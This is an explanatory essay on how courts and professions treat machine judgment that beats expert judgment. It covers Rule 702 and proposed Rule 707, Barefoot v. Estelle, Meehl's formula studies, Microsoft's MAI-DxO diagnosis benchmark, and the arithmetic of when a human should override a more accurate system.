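# How courts and professions handle machine judgment that is better than expert judgment

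## What do courts and professions assume about human experts?

An expert is someone whose training or experience lets her judge matters that most people cannot. Courts depend on experts to interpret evidence, patients depend on them for diagnoses, and savers depend on them to look after money. The person who depends on an expert usually cannot check the work, and legal systems address this mainly through the law of expert evidence, the law of professional negligence, and fiduciary duty.

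Judges and legislators made these rules with human beings in mind. Machines now make some of the same judgments, sometimes better than people do. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites Google Health's system for reading mammograms, which by 2020 missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than human experts. A *statistically superior system* like this one has a lower measured error rate on a defined task than the experts it was compared with. Many such systems are also *opaque*, meaning that their users, and sometimes their developers, cannot say why the system produced a given output.

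### The three bodies of rules

An ordinary witness tells a court what she saw or heard. An expert witness may also give an opinion, on the ground that the judge or jury could not reach a sound conclusion without help. American judges screen expert witnesses before the jury hears them, a task known as *gatekeeping*. According to Saks (2023), the witness must have enough knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the testimony must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the US Supreme Court interpreted in *Daubert* (1993). The opposing side may then cross-examine the expert and call one of its own. In *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a party who disputes a witness's evidence must generally challenge it in cross-examination. *Supreme Court clarifies position on uncontroverted evidence*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains that this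 rule is meant to be fair to the parties, the court, and the witness whose evidence the judge might reject.

Professional negligence law determines when a professional must pay for harm she has caused. The injured person has to prove that the professional fell below the *standard of care*, the level of conduct she must meet to avoid liability, and that this failure caused the harm, so a wrong answer alone is not enough. Courts set the standard by looking at her peers. Berz explains that a doctor must show the skill of an ordinary doctor in the same field. Under the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* decisions, English courts normally accept a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion supports, provided it has a logical basis. Following published guidelines gives a doctor strong evidence that she acted reasonably, and a court may infer negligence if she departs from them without explanation.

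A *fiduciary* is a person whom the law binds to act with care and loyalty for another, such as a company director, trustee, investment adviser or lawyer. The duty of care is roughly the same as in negligence law, and requires the fiduciary to inform herself and decide prudently. The duty of loyalty is stricter. A trustee who makes a secret profit from her position must generally hand it over even if the beneficiary lost nothing, because the beneficiary had no practical way of watching her. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), a philosophy paper, describes the same dependence: people trust lawyers to interpret statutes and auditors to check accounts, often without understanding most of their reasons. Fiduciaries need experts too, and company directors have a limited right to rely on expert advice.

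### Reasons, questions, blame and skill

These bodies of rules share four assumptions about the expert: she can give reasons for her judgment, others can question her about them, someone can hold her to blame if she was careless or dishonest, and she is at least as good a judge as anyone or anything else available.

Courts treat an expert's opinion differently if it comes without reasons. The judges in *TUI* listed exceptions to the duty to cross-examine, and Mondaq's *Can uncontroverted expert evidence be rejected* sets them out. One exception covers a bare *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"), an opinion that an expert asserts with no reasoning at all. It does not cover reasoning that is merely weak. An opaque system that returns only "87 percent probability of cancer" has produced a bare *ipse dixit*, however often such figures turn out to be right.

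A human expert may also keep her reasons to herself, but Lange argues that her colleagues can partly reconstruct her thinking from the framework they share. Many machine-learning models can't be understood this way. The contrast is probably less sharp than it sounds, because experienced radiologists recognize some abnormalities at a glance and work out the explanation afterwards, and some newer systems supply text with their output. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system that Strong and colleagues built on a language model. When it passes an uncertain case to a clinician, it adds a summary of the main reasons for and against the diagnosis. Such text may not reflect what produced the output, though the same doubt applies to people's explanations.

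Machine judgment is also hard to cross-examine. Cross-examination works partly because human witnesses show signs of unreliability. They hesitate, contradict themselves, or turn out to have ignored the accepted methods of their field. Lange calls these signs failure markers and finds them missing in machines. A lawyer can question the developer, or the doctor who used the system, but neither of them formed the opinion. However, researchers can run a machine on thousands of cases with known answers, in conditions like those of its use, and count the errors, which would be impractical with a human witness. This is called *validation*, and it is arguably better evidence of reliability than anything a barrister could draw out through cross-examination.

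An error rate describes a population of cases, though, while a court has to decide a single case. Berz holds that mathematical probability offers little help with the odds in an individual case, which seems too strong. A human expert's track record is also a statistic, and a judge who knows nothing else about two opinions has good reason to prefer the one from a source that errs 2 percent of the time rather than 20 percent. But an error rate doesn't explain what happened to a particular patient, which is what the parties dispute in most lawsuits.

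An expert who errs badly can lose a lawsuit, a license or a reputation, which gives her a reason to take care. A machine has nothing to lose, so responsibility has to fall on the manufacturer, the hospital or the professional who used it. *Explainability matters* (2025), a study of liability rules in healthcare, suggests that responsibility may shift back and forth between the manufacturer and the medical side, depending on how much of the work the system does, its role in the diagnosis, and how explainable it is. The rule that makes employers answer for their staff also fits machines poorly because, as Berz notes, the hospital does not employ the system, and a distant company designs and controls it. Berz would keep the clinician as the legally accountable decision-maker, while asking more of the institutions that approve such tools. The patient could then sue the clinician, who may have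 had no way to spot the error.

The belief that the expert is the best judge available has always been hard to reconcile with the other assumptions. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* recalls Judge Learned Hand's 1901 question of how a jury can choose between two experts when it needs them because it lacks their knowledge. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng extends the worry to judges, who have to screen experts without being experts themselves. Negligence law largely avoids the problem by relying on the profession's judgment, which is sensible as long as nobody outside the profession does the job better.

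When a system is statistically superior, the human expert no longer fits the assumption. If a radiologist misses a tumor that a machine finds, but every competent radiologist would have missed it too, a comparison with peers will excuse the miss. Berz defends that result up to a point, arguing that the standard of care concerns what a human decision-maker could reasonably grasp and act on, and that a machine's better average does not change this by itself.

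### Deference, reliance and delegation

The legal consequences of using a machine's judgment depend on how people use it. Suppose a hospital has a system that checks head scans for bleeding, and tests have shown that it makes fewer mistakes than the hospital's radiologists. A radiologist sees no bleed on a scan, but the system marks one.

She might look again at the marked spot, take account of the system's record, consider the patient's history and reach her own conclusion. This is *reliance*, which means using another's judgment as a ground for one's own decision while staying answerable for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes radiologists' work this way. They treat the output as supporting information, which they may accept, ignore or override, and they remain responsible for an accurate diagnosis. An *override* is a human decision that departs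 from the machine's recommendation, so here the radiologist overrides the system if she reports no bleed.

Or she might report a bleed only because the system marked one and she knows it is more accurate than she is. This is *deference*, which means adopting another's judgment because of its source, without deciding the question independently.

*Delegation* means handing over the decision itself, to another person or to a machine. Here the hospital would have no radiologist decide about the scan, though it could do this for only some scans. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes a system named CoDoC that sorts cases one at a time. A predictive model reads the image and attaches a confidence score, and a second program uses the score to either accept the reading or pass the image to a clinician. In the fullest form of delegation, staff treat a system's diagnoses as final, with no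 human review. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, describes a slightly weaker form. Review is possible but not mandatory, and staff under pressure act on the output without it, so a clinic can end up delegating decisions without anyone having chosen to.

Deference is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because a radiologist who deferred to the system signs the same report as one who relied on it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* leaves accountability with the clinician wherever a clinician reviews and endorses an output. That rule suits reliance, but it suits less well a clinician who endorses drafts all day and seldom forms a view of her own. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) sets out three scenarios for 2035: a machine that assists, a machine that drafts reports for the radiologist to validate,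 and a machine that works alone while humans audit it. In all three, machines handle far more of the routine reading and the radiologist remains the accountable clinical authority.

Would it be wrong for her to defer? There is a serious argument that she should. Philosophers call the position preemptionism, and Lange sets out its application to machines. If a source reliably outperforms you, your best route to the truth is to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your weaker judgment risks dragging the accuracy down. Lange rejects this and proposes that the output should count as one weighty reason among the user's others. She should defer by default, but withhold or revisit her deference in four situations:

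- The case lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, for instance a child's scan when the tests covered only adults.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable human or machine disagrees with it.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as an operation the patient had last week.

In a routine case, Lange's scheme gives the same result as preemptionism because the radiologist follows the machine under both. His scheme differs in its exceptions, and the machine's opacity makes the last of these hard to apply. The radiologist may know about the operation but be unable to tell whether the system had detected its traces in the image. Lange himself warns that users tend to assume a successful machine has already taken their reasons into account. His scheme also requires a radiologist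 who is still practiced enough to notice when an exception applies, and he hopes that looking for exceptions will keep her in practice.

### Credentials without measured accuracy: *Barefoot v. Estelle*

The expert who gives reasons, answers questions and knows best is partly an ideal. American courts have accepted much less from human experts, most famously in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a US Supreme Court case.

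In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. The jury then had to decide whether there was a probability that he would commit further violent crimes and so be a continuing threat to society. Texas law required a death sentence if the jury answered yes to this question and to another about whether the killing was deliberate. The prosecution called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to. The prosecutor described him in a long hypothetical question, which included his four earlier nonviolent convictions, and asked for their opinion. Both said he would probably be violent again. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury deliberated for an hour and answered yes to both questions.

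Barefoot argued that psychiatrists cannot predict dangerousness reliably enough to testify about it in court. The American Psychiatric Association supported him, telling the Supreme Court that about two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence are wrong. Justice White, writing for the majority, did not dispute the figure. He observed that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and he trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak testimony. He added that an expert who claims total certainty is easier to discredit.

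The trial record gives little support to that confidence. Defense counsel cross-examined the two men about the studies. Holbrook replied that he knew many of them and disagreed. Grigson said that he was unfamiliar with most of them and that only a small minority of psychiatrists, and certainly not the American Psychiatric Association, accepted their conclusions. A task force of that association had described a 90 percent error rate as the state of the art in 1974, but the defense called no expert to testify to this. The jury had to rely on the two men's credentials. Holbrook had been chief of psychiatric services for the Texas prisons, and Grigson said he had examined between thirty and forty thousand people.

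Justice Blackmun wrote in dissent that the two psychiatrists had no expertise at all in predicting violence. He said that a layman with the relevant statistics could predict it at least as well as a psychiatrist, and possibly better, and that statistical prediction was clearly more reliable than clinical judgment. So in 1983 the Court had before it the possibility that a calculation might be more accurate than the expert, but this did not change the outcome.

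The justices were deciding whether the Constitution forbade the testimony in a state trial, and they made no finding that the predictions were reliable. The one-in-three figure came from research on mentally ill people in institutions who had already been violent. Blackmun went beyond that research when he gave the two psychiatrists no more than a one in three chance of being right about Barefoot. The lower court had found that predictions improve markedly where there is a pattern of repeated violence, but as Blackmun pointed out, the prosecution had shown no such pattern. The law allowed Holbrook and Grigson to testify even though nobody knew how accurate they were.

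Blaming the expert did little to correct the problem either. The American Psychiatric Association later expelled Grigson, in part for diagnosing people he had not examined, according to Beil in *Groups expel psychiatrist known for murder cases*. Perlin, Harmon and colleagues (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, count at least fifty-seven cases in which he testified after the expulsion. They also find that *Daubert* and the decisions following it have had "negligible impact" on this kind of testimony, and that the federal appeals court covering Texas has repeatedly refused to treat *Barefoot* as overruled.

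The problem extends beyond psychiatry. Saks describes arson investigators, who for decades relied on nearly two dozen physical signs of a deliberately set fire, until experiments showed that the signs could not distinguish set fires from accidental ones. If a court admitted witnesses like these because of their experience but rejected a well-tested machine because it gave no reasons, it would be holding the machine to a standard it had waived for people. Asking human experts for their error rates as well seems wiser than relaxing the standard for machines.

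In *Billie Wayne Coble v. The State of Texas* (2010), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals accepted that the prosecution's witness, Dr. Coons, was a genuine forensic psychiatrist with a long career, but faulted him for citing no books, articles or colleagues to support his method of predicting dangerousness. The court ruled his testimony unreliable but still upheld the death sentence, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Expert Who Predicted "Future Dangerousness" in Texas Death Cases Ruled Unreliable* (2025) records. A concurring opinion would have admitted the testimony, noting that the defense had produced no books, articles or psychiatrists to show that the method was inappropriate.

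## Where do machines outperform experts, and who is right when they disagree?

By 1983, when Justice Blackmun wrote that statistical prediction was more reliable than clinical judgment, psychologists had been comparing the two for decades. They tested crude formulas, often just a few facts with a weight attached to each, but in nearly every study the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians.

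### Formulas against clinicians

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked which of two ways of combining information gives better predictions. A clinician reads the file, thinks about the person and forms an opinion. A statistical rule combines the information by a fixed procedure, such as multiplying each fact by a weight and adding up the results.

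The facts that go into an equation can come from anywhere, including the clinician. In one early study, the equation used the kind of vague impressions that psychiatric staff formed every day. It predicted markedly better than the staff did, even though the outcome ratings were probably biased in the staff's favor. The staff were apparently better at observing patients than at combining their observations into a prediction.

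Meehl found about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's, on outcomes such as whether a parolee would stay out of jail. The formula equaled or beat the clinician in all of them. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, Meehl also had to persuade colleagues that the two methods really conflicted, and he answered a long list of objections.

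In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer looked at studies in which clinicians had interviews and other information that the formula lacked, and still found no evidence that the clinicians did better. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that a formula could beat expert judgment even with randomly chosen weights, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. The likely explanation is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a person's answer varies with fatigue, recent cases and whatever detail stands out.

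Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence again in 1989 and reached the same conclusion. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published an analysis of 136 studies from many fields. Meehl wrote in his 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that clinicians did better in no more than 5 percent of the studies. Many of the rest were ties, so formulas usually match or beat clinicians. When they tie, the formula is still the better choice if it is cheaper.

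People had to decide which facts mattered, collect them and record them in a form these formulas could use. A defender of clinical judgment could reply that the real skill lay in that work. Newer systems do much of it too.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that decides what to ask a patient and which tests to order. The system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), runs a language model in several roles at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks tests that would tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for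 errors of form.

The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which they turned into a kind of interview. The doctor or the system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, then gives one final diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the real doctors never ran a requested test, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the doctor or system was on the wrong track. Another model compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and accepts it if the patient's treatment would have been largely the same.

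MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of these cases, as EconoTimes reports in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

In the earlier version, Nori and colleagues barred their 21 physicians from using search engines, partly because the published cases are easy to find online, and those physicians averaged 20 percent. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that such conditions remove much of what makes up real practice, including textbooks. The two physician scores on the hard cases partly support this objection, since access to references narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47.

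The choice of doctors may matter more. Of the 21 in the earlier version, 17 were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The *Science* comparison also used generalists working alone. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) points out that specialists or whole teams normally handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues concede this and ask whether such a system can be fairly compared with one physician or should be compared with an entire hospital.

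Negligence law compares doctors with their peers, so whether the machine counts as better depends on who would otherwise have treated the patient. A generalist in a remote clinic, with nobody to refer patients to, is close to the doctors in the study. A patient at a teaching hospital would have seen a specialist. The 83-to-36 result shows that the system is statistically superior to generalists on these cases, but not that it would have beaten that specialist.

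Nori and colleagues also note that every patient in the journal's cases was seriously ill, so the test could not measure how often the system finds disease in people who have none. A system could do very well on such cases and still send many healthy people for biopsies. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary medicine, and the machine's lead there is smaller but still large, at 33 points instead of 47.

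The score also depends on the particular combination of software. Begeek reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, used alone with a simple prompt, scored 78.9 percent on the hard cases, so MAI-DxO added only about four points to its accuracy, while cutting the cost of tests by about $3,000 a case. GPT-5.5, a newer model, scored only about 72 percent alone but almost 87 percent inside MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO made almost no difference. A hospital that replaces a model with its successor therefore can't assume that the old error rate still holds, even if the successor is generally more capable.

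Finally, the patients were simulated. Doctors typed questions into a chat window, and nobody had to calm a frightened person, notice a limp or wait two days for a result. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which consenting patients will talk to the system in addition to receiving their usual care. Researchers will then compare its assessments with the physicians'.

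### Other comparisons

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 came closer to real practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess gave an OpenAI reasoning model diagnostic tasks, some of which used the records of patients the emergency department had already treated. Overall, the model matched and often outperformed the doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one patient whose symptoms the model correctly traced to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Because the model worked from old records, nobody acted on its answers, so the study could not show whether using them would have helped patients.

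Some comparisons do include specialists. Berz cites an international study of ultrasound images in which a neural network detected ovarian cancer better than both expert and non-expert examiners. Outperforming specialists is stronger evidence of superiority than outperforming generalists, but the task is much narrower because the network detects one disease in one kind of image.

Performance can also vary between steps of the same job. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarizes a study in which Arya Rao and colleagues tested several language models on successive stages of clinical reasoning. The models were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but weaker at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. Doctors use that list early on to decide what to rule out first. By contrast, epocrates'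 *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) draws on the Harvard study to recommend such models for second opinions, especially early in care, when information is limited. The two studies used different models and scoring, which may account for the conflict. In any case, a hospital would want to test a system at the step where its staff will use it.

Medicine suits these tests because a biopsy or the later course of an illness often shows who was right. Some legal tasks can be checked in a similar way. Parole boards eventually learn who reoffended, and researchers can test document-review and DNA software on samples with known answers. Errors are harder to count in other work, because whether a contract clause is enforceable may stay uncertain until a court rules, and a sensible investment can lose money. A system's record in diagnosis is no evidence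 that it drafts wills or picks pension funds better than a professional.

Berz warns that overall gains may also mask systematic harm to minorities. Suppose a system is right for 92 percent of patients in a group that makes up 90 percent of a hospital's caseload, but for only 72 percent of the remaining patients, perhaps because its developers had little data on such patients. Doctors are right 80 percent of the time for both groups. The system's overall accuracy is 90 percent, ten points above the doctors', but patients in the smaller group are better off with a doctor.

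### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a machine is more accurate than the expert who uses it, and they disagree about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. The probability that the machine is right in that case depends only on the machine's overall probability of being right (*m*), the expert's overall probability of being right (*h*), and the share of cases in which they disagree (*D*).

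When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so these cases add equally to both scores. The whole difference between *m* and *h* must come from the disagreements. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If the machine is right in a share *x* of the disagreements, the expert is right in the remaining 1 − *x*, which gives:

*m* − *h* = *xD* − (1 − *x*)*D* = (2*x* − 1)*D*

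Solving for *x*:

*x* = 1/2 + (*m* − *h*) / (2*D*)

Suppose a machine is right 90 percent of the time, an expert is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, so the expert is no more likely to err on the cases the machine gets wrong than on any others. The machine is right and the expert wrong in 22.5 percent of cases (0.90 × 0.25), and the reverse is true in 7.5 percent (0.10 × 0.75). They therefore disagree in 30 percent of cases (*D* = 0.30), and the machine is right in 75 percent of those disagreements (0.225 / 0.30).

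Independence is a strong assumption, because a blurred scan is hard for everybody. With the same two accuracy rates, *D* can be anything from 0.15 to 0.35, and it determines how much the expert could possibly contribute:

| Share of cases in dispute (*D*) | Machine right when they disagree | Cases per 1,000 where only the expert is right | Correct total if she overrides in exactly those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
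| 0.15 | 100% | 0 | 900 |
| 0.20 | 87.5% | 25 | 925 |
| 0.30 | 75% | 75 | 975 |
| 0.35 | 71% | 100 | 1,000 |

In the top row, the expert makes every mistake the machine makes and some others, so she can never correct it. In the bottom row, the expert and the machine never make the same mistake. An expert whose mistakes differ from the machine's is therefore more useful as a check than an equally accurate expert who makes the same mistakes as the machine.

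The formula does not apply directly to MAI-DxO's cases, because two people can propose different diagnoses and both be wrong. The published scores still limit how often the physicians could have been right when the system was wrong. The system missed 17 percent of the hard cases, so this could have happened in at most 17 percent of them. Even at that maximum, the system would have been right and the physicians wrong in 64 percent. If both scores describe the same cases, the system was therefore right in at least 79 percent of the cases where only one side was right. The same reasoning gives at least 73 percent for the emergency cases.

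### When overriding pays

In the earlier example, the expert is right 75 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 300 times. The machine is right in 225 of these disagreements and the expert in 75. The expert gets 900 cases right if she always follows the machine and 750 if she always follows her own view.

Suppose she overrides the machine in 60 of the 300 disagreements. If she picks them at random, she will be right in about a quarter. She will correct about 15 of the machine's errors and overturn about 45 of its correct answers, so the total number of correct answers will fall from 900 to about 870. But if she chooses well and is right in 36 of the 60, she will correct 36 errors and overturn 24 correct answers, and the total will rise to 912.

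The expert breaks even when half her overrides are right. She is right in only a quarter of all disagreements, so she has to pick out the ones in which she is twice as likely to be right as usual. An expert who is worse than the machine on average can still add value, but only if she knows when to overrule it. A license or a long career is mostly evidence of her ordinary accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether she has this ability.

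The break-even point moves when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing a bleed does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a radiologist who suspects a bleed that the machine has not marked should override it if the chance that she is right is above 10 percent. At 10 percent, ten overrides would on average catch one bleed and raise nine false alarms, so they would prevent as much harm as they caused. A hospital that judged her only by the share of her overrides that proved correct would discourage useful overrides.

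An expert can sometimes tell that she should overrule the machine because she has a fact that it lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The recent operation in Lange's list of exceptions is the same kind of fact.

She might also know where the machine is weak. In the example of the hospital with two groups of patients, the system is right 72 percent of the time for the smaller group, and the doctors are right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the formula shows that the doctor is right in about 61 percent of disagreements over these patients, so she would do better to override the system every time. She can do this without special insight, provided someone has measured the system's accuracy for that group separately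 and told her the result.

Often she will have neither, only a feeling that the machine is wrong in this case. That feeling is useful if it is stronger in the 75 disagreements where she is right than in the 225 where she is wrong. Researchers can't tell whether it is from separate accuracy scores for the machine and the expert. They need trials in which experts work with the machine.

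## How does a court test an expert opinion that no person formed?

A machine may be more accurate than any available expert, but a jury hears its output only if a judge admits it. An expert witness may use the output to form an opinion that she then defends herself, or a party may offer the output alone, much as it would offer a photograph. American judges have screened expert opinions for a century, but the rules they apply are written for witnesses, and a party that offers the output alone may have no expert to screen.

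### From *Frye* to Rule 702

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington excluded the results of an early lie detector, which inferred deception from changes in blood pressure. The court held that a scientific technique must have gained general acceptance in its field before a jury may hear about it. Several states, including New York, still use this test. The judge doesn't have to evaluate the science herself, only find out whether specialists accept it. But the test excludes a sound new method until specialists accept it, and it admits unsound methods that they accept without ever having checked, such as the signs arson investigators used to decide that a fire had been set.

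The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert* (1993), a suit over birth defects that two families blamed on an anti-nausea drug. Justice Blackmun, who had dissented in *Barefoot*, wrote the opinion. Trial judges now had to examine an expert's method themselves. Blackmun suggested that they consider whether the field accepted the method, which had been the test under *Frye*, along with whether anyone had tested it, whether it had been peer reviewed, how often it erred, and whether there were standards for carrying it out.

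*Kumho Tire* (1999) extended the duty to experts of every kind. The witness in that case was an engineer who had looked at and felt a blown tire and concluded that a defect had caused the blowout. The Court let judges choose which *Daubert* considerations suited the expertise, but it did not let them exempt an opinion from testing because it came from experience rather than science.

The rule-makers then wrote these decisions into Rule 702. The witness must have expert qualifications, and the party calling her must satisfy four requirements:

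- (a) Her specialized knowledge will help the jury, or a judge sitting without one, to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- (b) Her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- (c) It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- (d) Her opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets all four requirements. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these matters to the jury. If an economist projects ten years of lost profits from three months of sales, the judge must decide under requirement (b) whether three months is enough, and the amended text makes it plain that she can't leave that question to the jury. "More likely than not"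 describes how confident she must be that the method is reliable, and a method doesn't become reliable by being right 51 percent of the time.

An expert who uses a machine has to satisfy the same rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, collected recent examples for its May 2026 meeting. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a damages expert used two commercial tools to value eight patents. He could not explain how the first one calculated its scores. He understood the second, but he weighted all its inputs equally, including the number of inventors named on a patent, and had no reason to connect them to a patent's value. The court excluded his testimony. Equal weights are not a fault in themselves, since Dawes and Corrigan's formulas beat experts even with random weights, but Dawes and Corrigan could compare their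 predictions with outcomes.

In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute, an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot and could not recall what he had asked it. The judge tried Copilot and got a different figure each time from the same prompt. The court gave the expert's calculations no credence. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, an engineer had finished his report on a wood-splitting tool before he asked ChatGPT to confirm it. The court saw little risk in this because his conclusions rested on his own analysis and decades of experience. Courts seem willing to accept an expert's reliance on a machine if she can explain and defend it, but they may bar her from testifying if she merely defers to the machine.

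### The technician who pressed the button

Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through a face-recognition program and testifies that it returned the defendant's name. She does not know how the program works and offers no opinion of her own. A human face-comparison specialist who gave the same answer would have had to satisfy Rule 702. The officer is not testifying as an expert, so the rule does not clearly apply to her, and nobody has had to show that the program is reliable.

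The hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements, probably doesn't help either, because its purpose is to let parties cross-examine the person who made a statement, and here there is no such person. The remaining requirement is authentication, which means a party must show that an item is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the result of a process by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result.

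Rule 901 sets a much lower bar than Rule 702, although it sounds like a test of reliability. Under Rule 702, the judge must herself find it more likely than not that the method is reliable, while under Rule 901 she asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the item authentic. Rule 902(13) even lets a party use a written certificate instead of an authenticating witness.

The Eighth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little proof of accuracy a court may require. A woman who suspected that someone was stealing her mail posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother as a trial run, and it arrived. She then posted one to herself and traced it to Gafford's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but the court held that her testimony was enough under Rule 901(b)(9). One successful trial is weak evidence of accuracy, because a tracker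 that failed half the time would still have an even chance of passing. This probably did no harm here, since AirTags are familiar and work well. But under the same reasoning, one successful trial would be enough for a program that nobody had tested properly.

Judges sometimes demand more. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages that European police had compiled. The defense argued that police had probably used AI to make them. Prosecutors supported the spreadsheets only with a certificate that the files had been copied from a storage device, and the judge ruled that this was not enough. Professor Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, shared the worry but thought the ruling might be legally wrong because the judge had treated a question of reliability as one of authenticity.

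Some scholars would end the confusion by abolishing Rule 901(b)(9). Professor Edward Imwinkelried argues that it does not belong among the authentication rules. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* recounts Capra's warning that abolishing it could make it harder to authenticate simple machine evidence that nobody disputes.

It is unclear how often courts admit machine opinions without testing them. The Department of Justice told the committee that the problem had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that her colleagues were already seeing it. Her example was Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships is doing an analyst's job. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised on the proposal from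 the beginning, added that a judge could admit such an analysis today through a lay witness, without Rule 702 scrutiny.

Published decisions may understate the problem, because most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas without a judge ruling on the evidence. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued the St. Louis police after he was jailed largely because of a wrong face-recognition match. A rule of evidence would have done little for him when he was arrested. The officers had no training in the software, and the database consisted mostly of people of color who had received traffic tickets.

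### Rule 707, from first text to redraft

The committee proposed a new rule, Rule 707, and published it for comment in August 2025. It chose not to amend Rule 702 so soon after the 2023 amendment, and it thought a provision on machines would not fit well in a general rule. Under the proposal, if a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness, the court may admit it only if it meets the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d). The proposal exempts "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers. It omits Rule 702's requirement that an expert be qualified, because no person holds the opinion.

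The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought it covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the phrase "machine-generated evidence" includes a computer printout. Capra answered that the rule applied only to output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it, which a printed email is not. His reading of the text is fair, but so many lawyers misread the rule that new wording was plainly worthwhile.

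Others feared that the rule would make machine opinions easier to admit. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on the rules of civil litigation, wanted a presumption that such opinions are admissible only through an expert. Capra called the fear a misconception, because machine opinions are already easier to admit under current law than they would be under the rule. He is right about the law, but few lawyers now think of offering an expert's conclusion without the expert, and more might if a rule described how to do it.

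There was also a dispute about whether machines need their own standards. The U.S. Courts' packet for the January hearing includes testimony against borrowing Rule 702's vocabulary, which the rule's drafters wrote for human witnesses. Capra replied that separate standards would lead to absurd results because the same program would face one test if an expert testified about it and another if no expert did. His objection seems decisive as long as Rule 702 continues to govern experts who use AI.

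The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* records the group's endorsement of the rule, on the ground that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Professor Maura Grossman also supported it, and expected judges to manage most disputes through early disclosure without a full hearing each time. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to wait and see what problems arose. The Department of Justice told the committee that it did not want a Rule 707.

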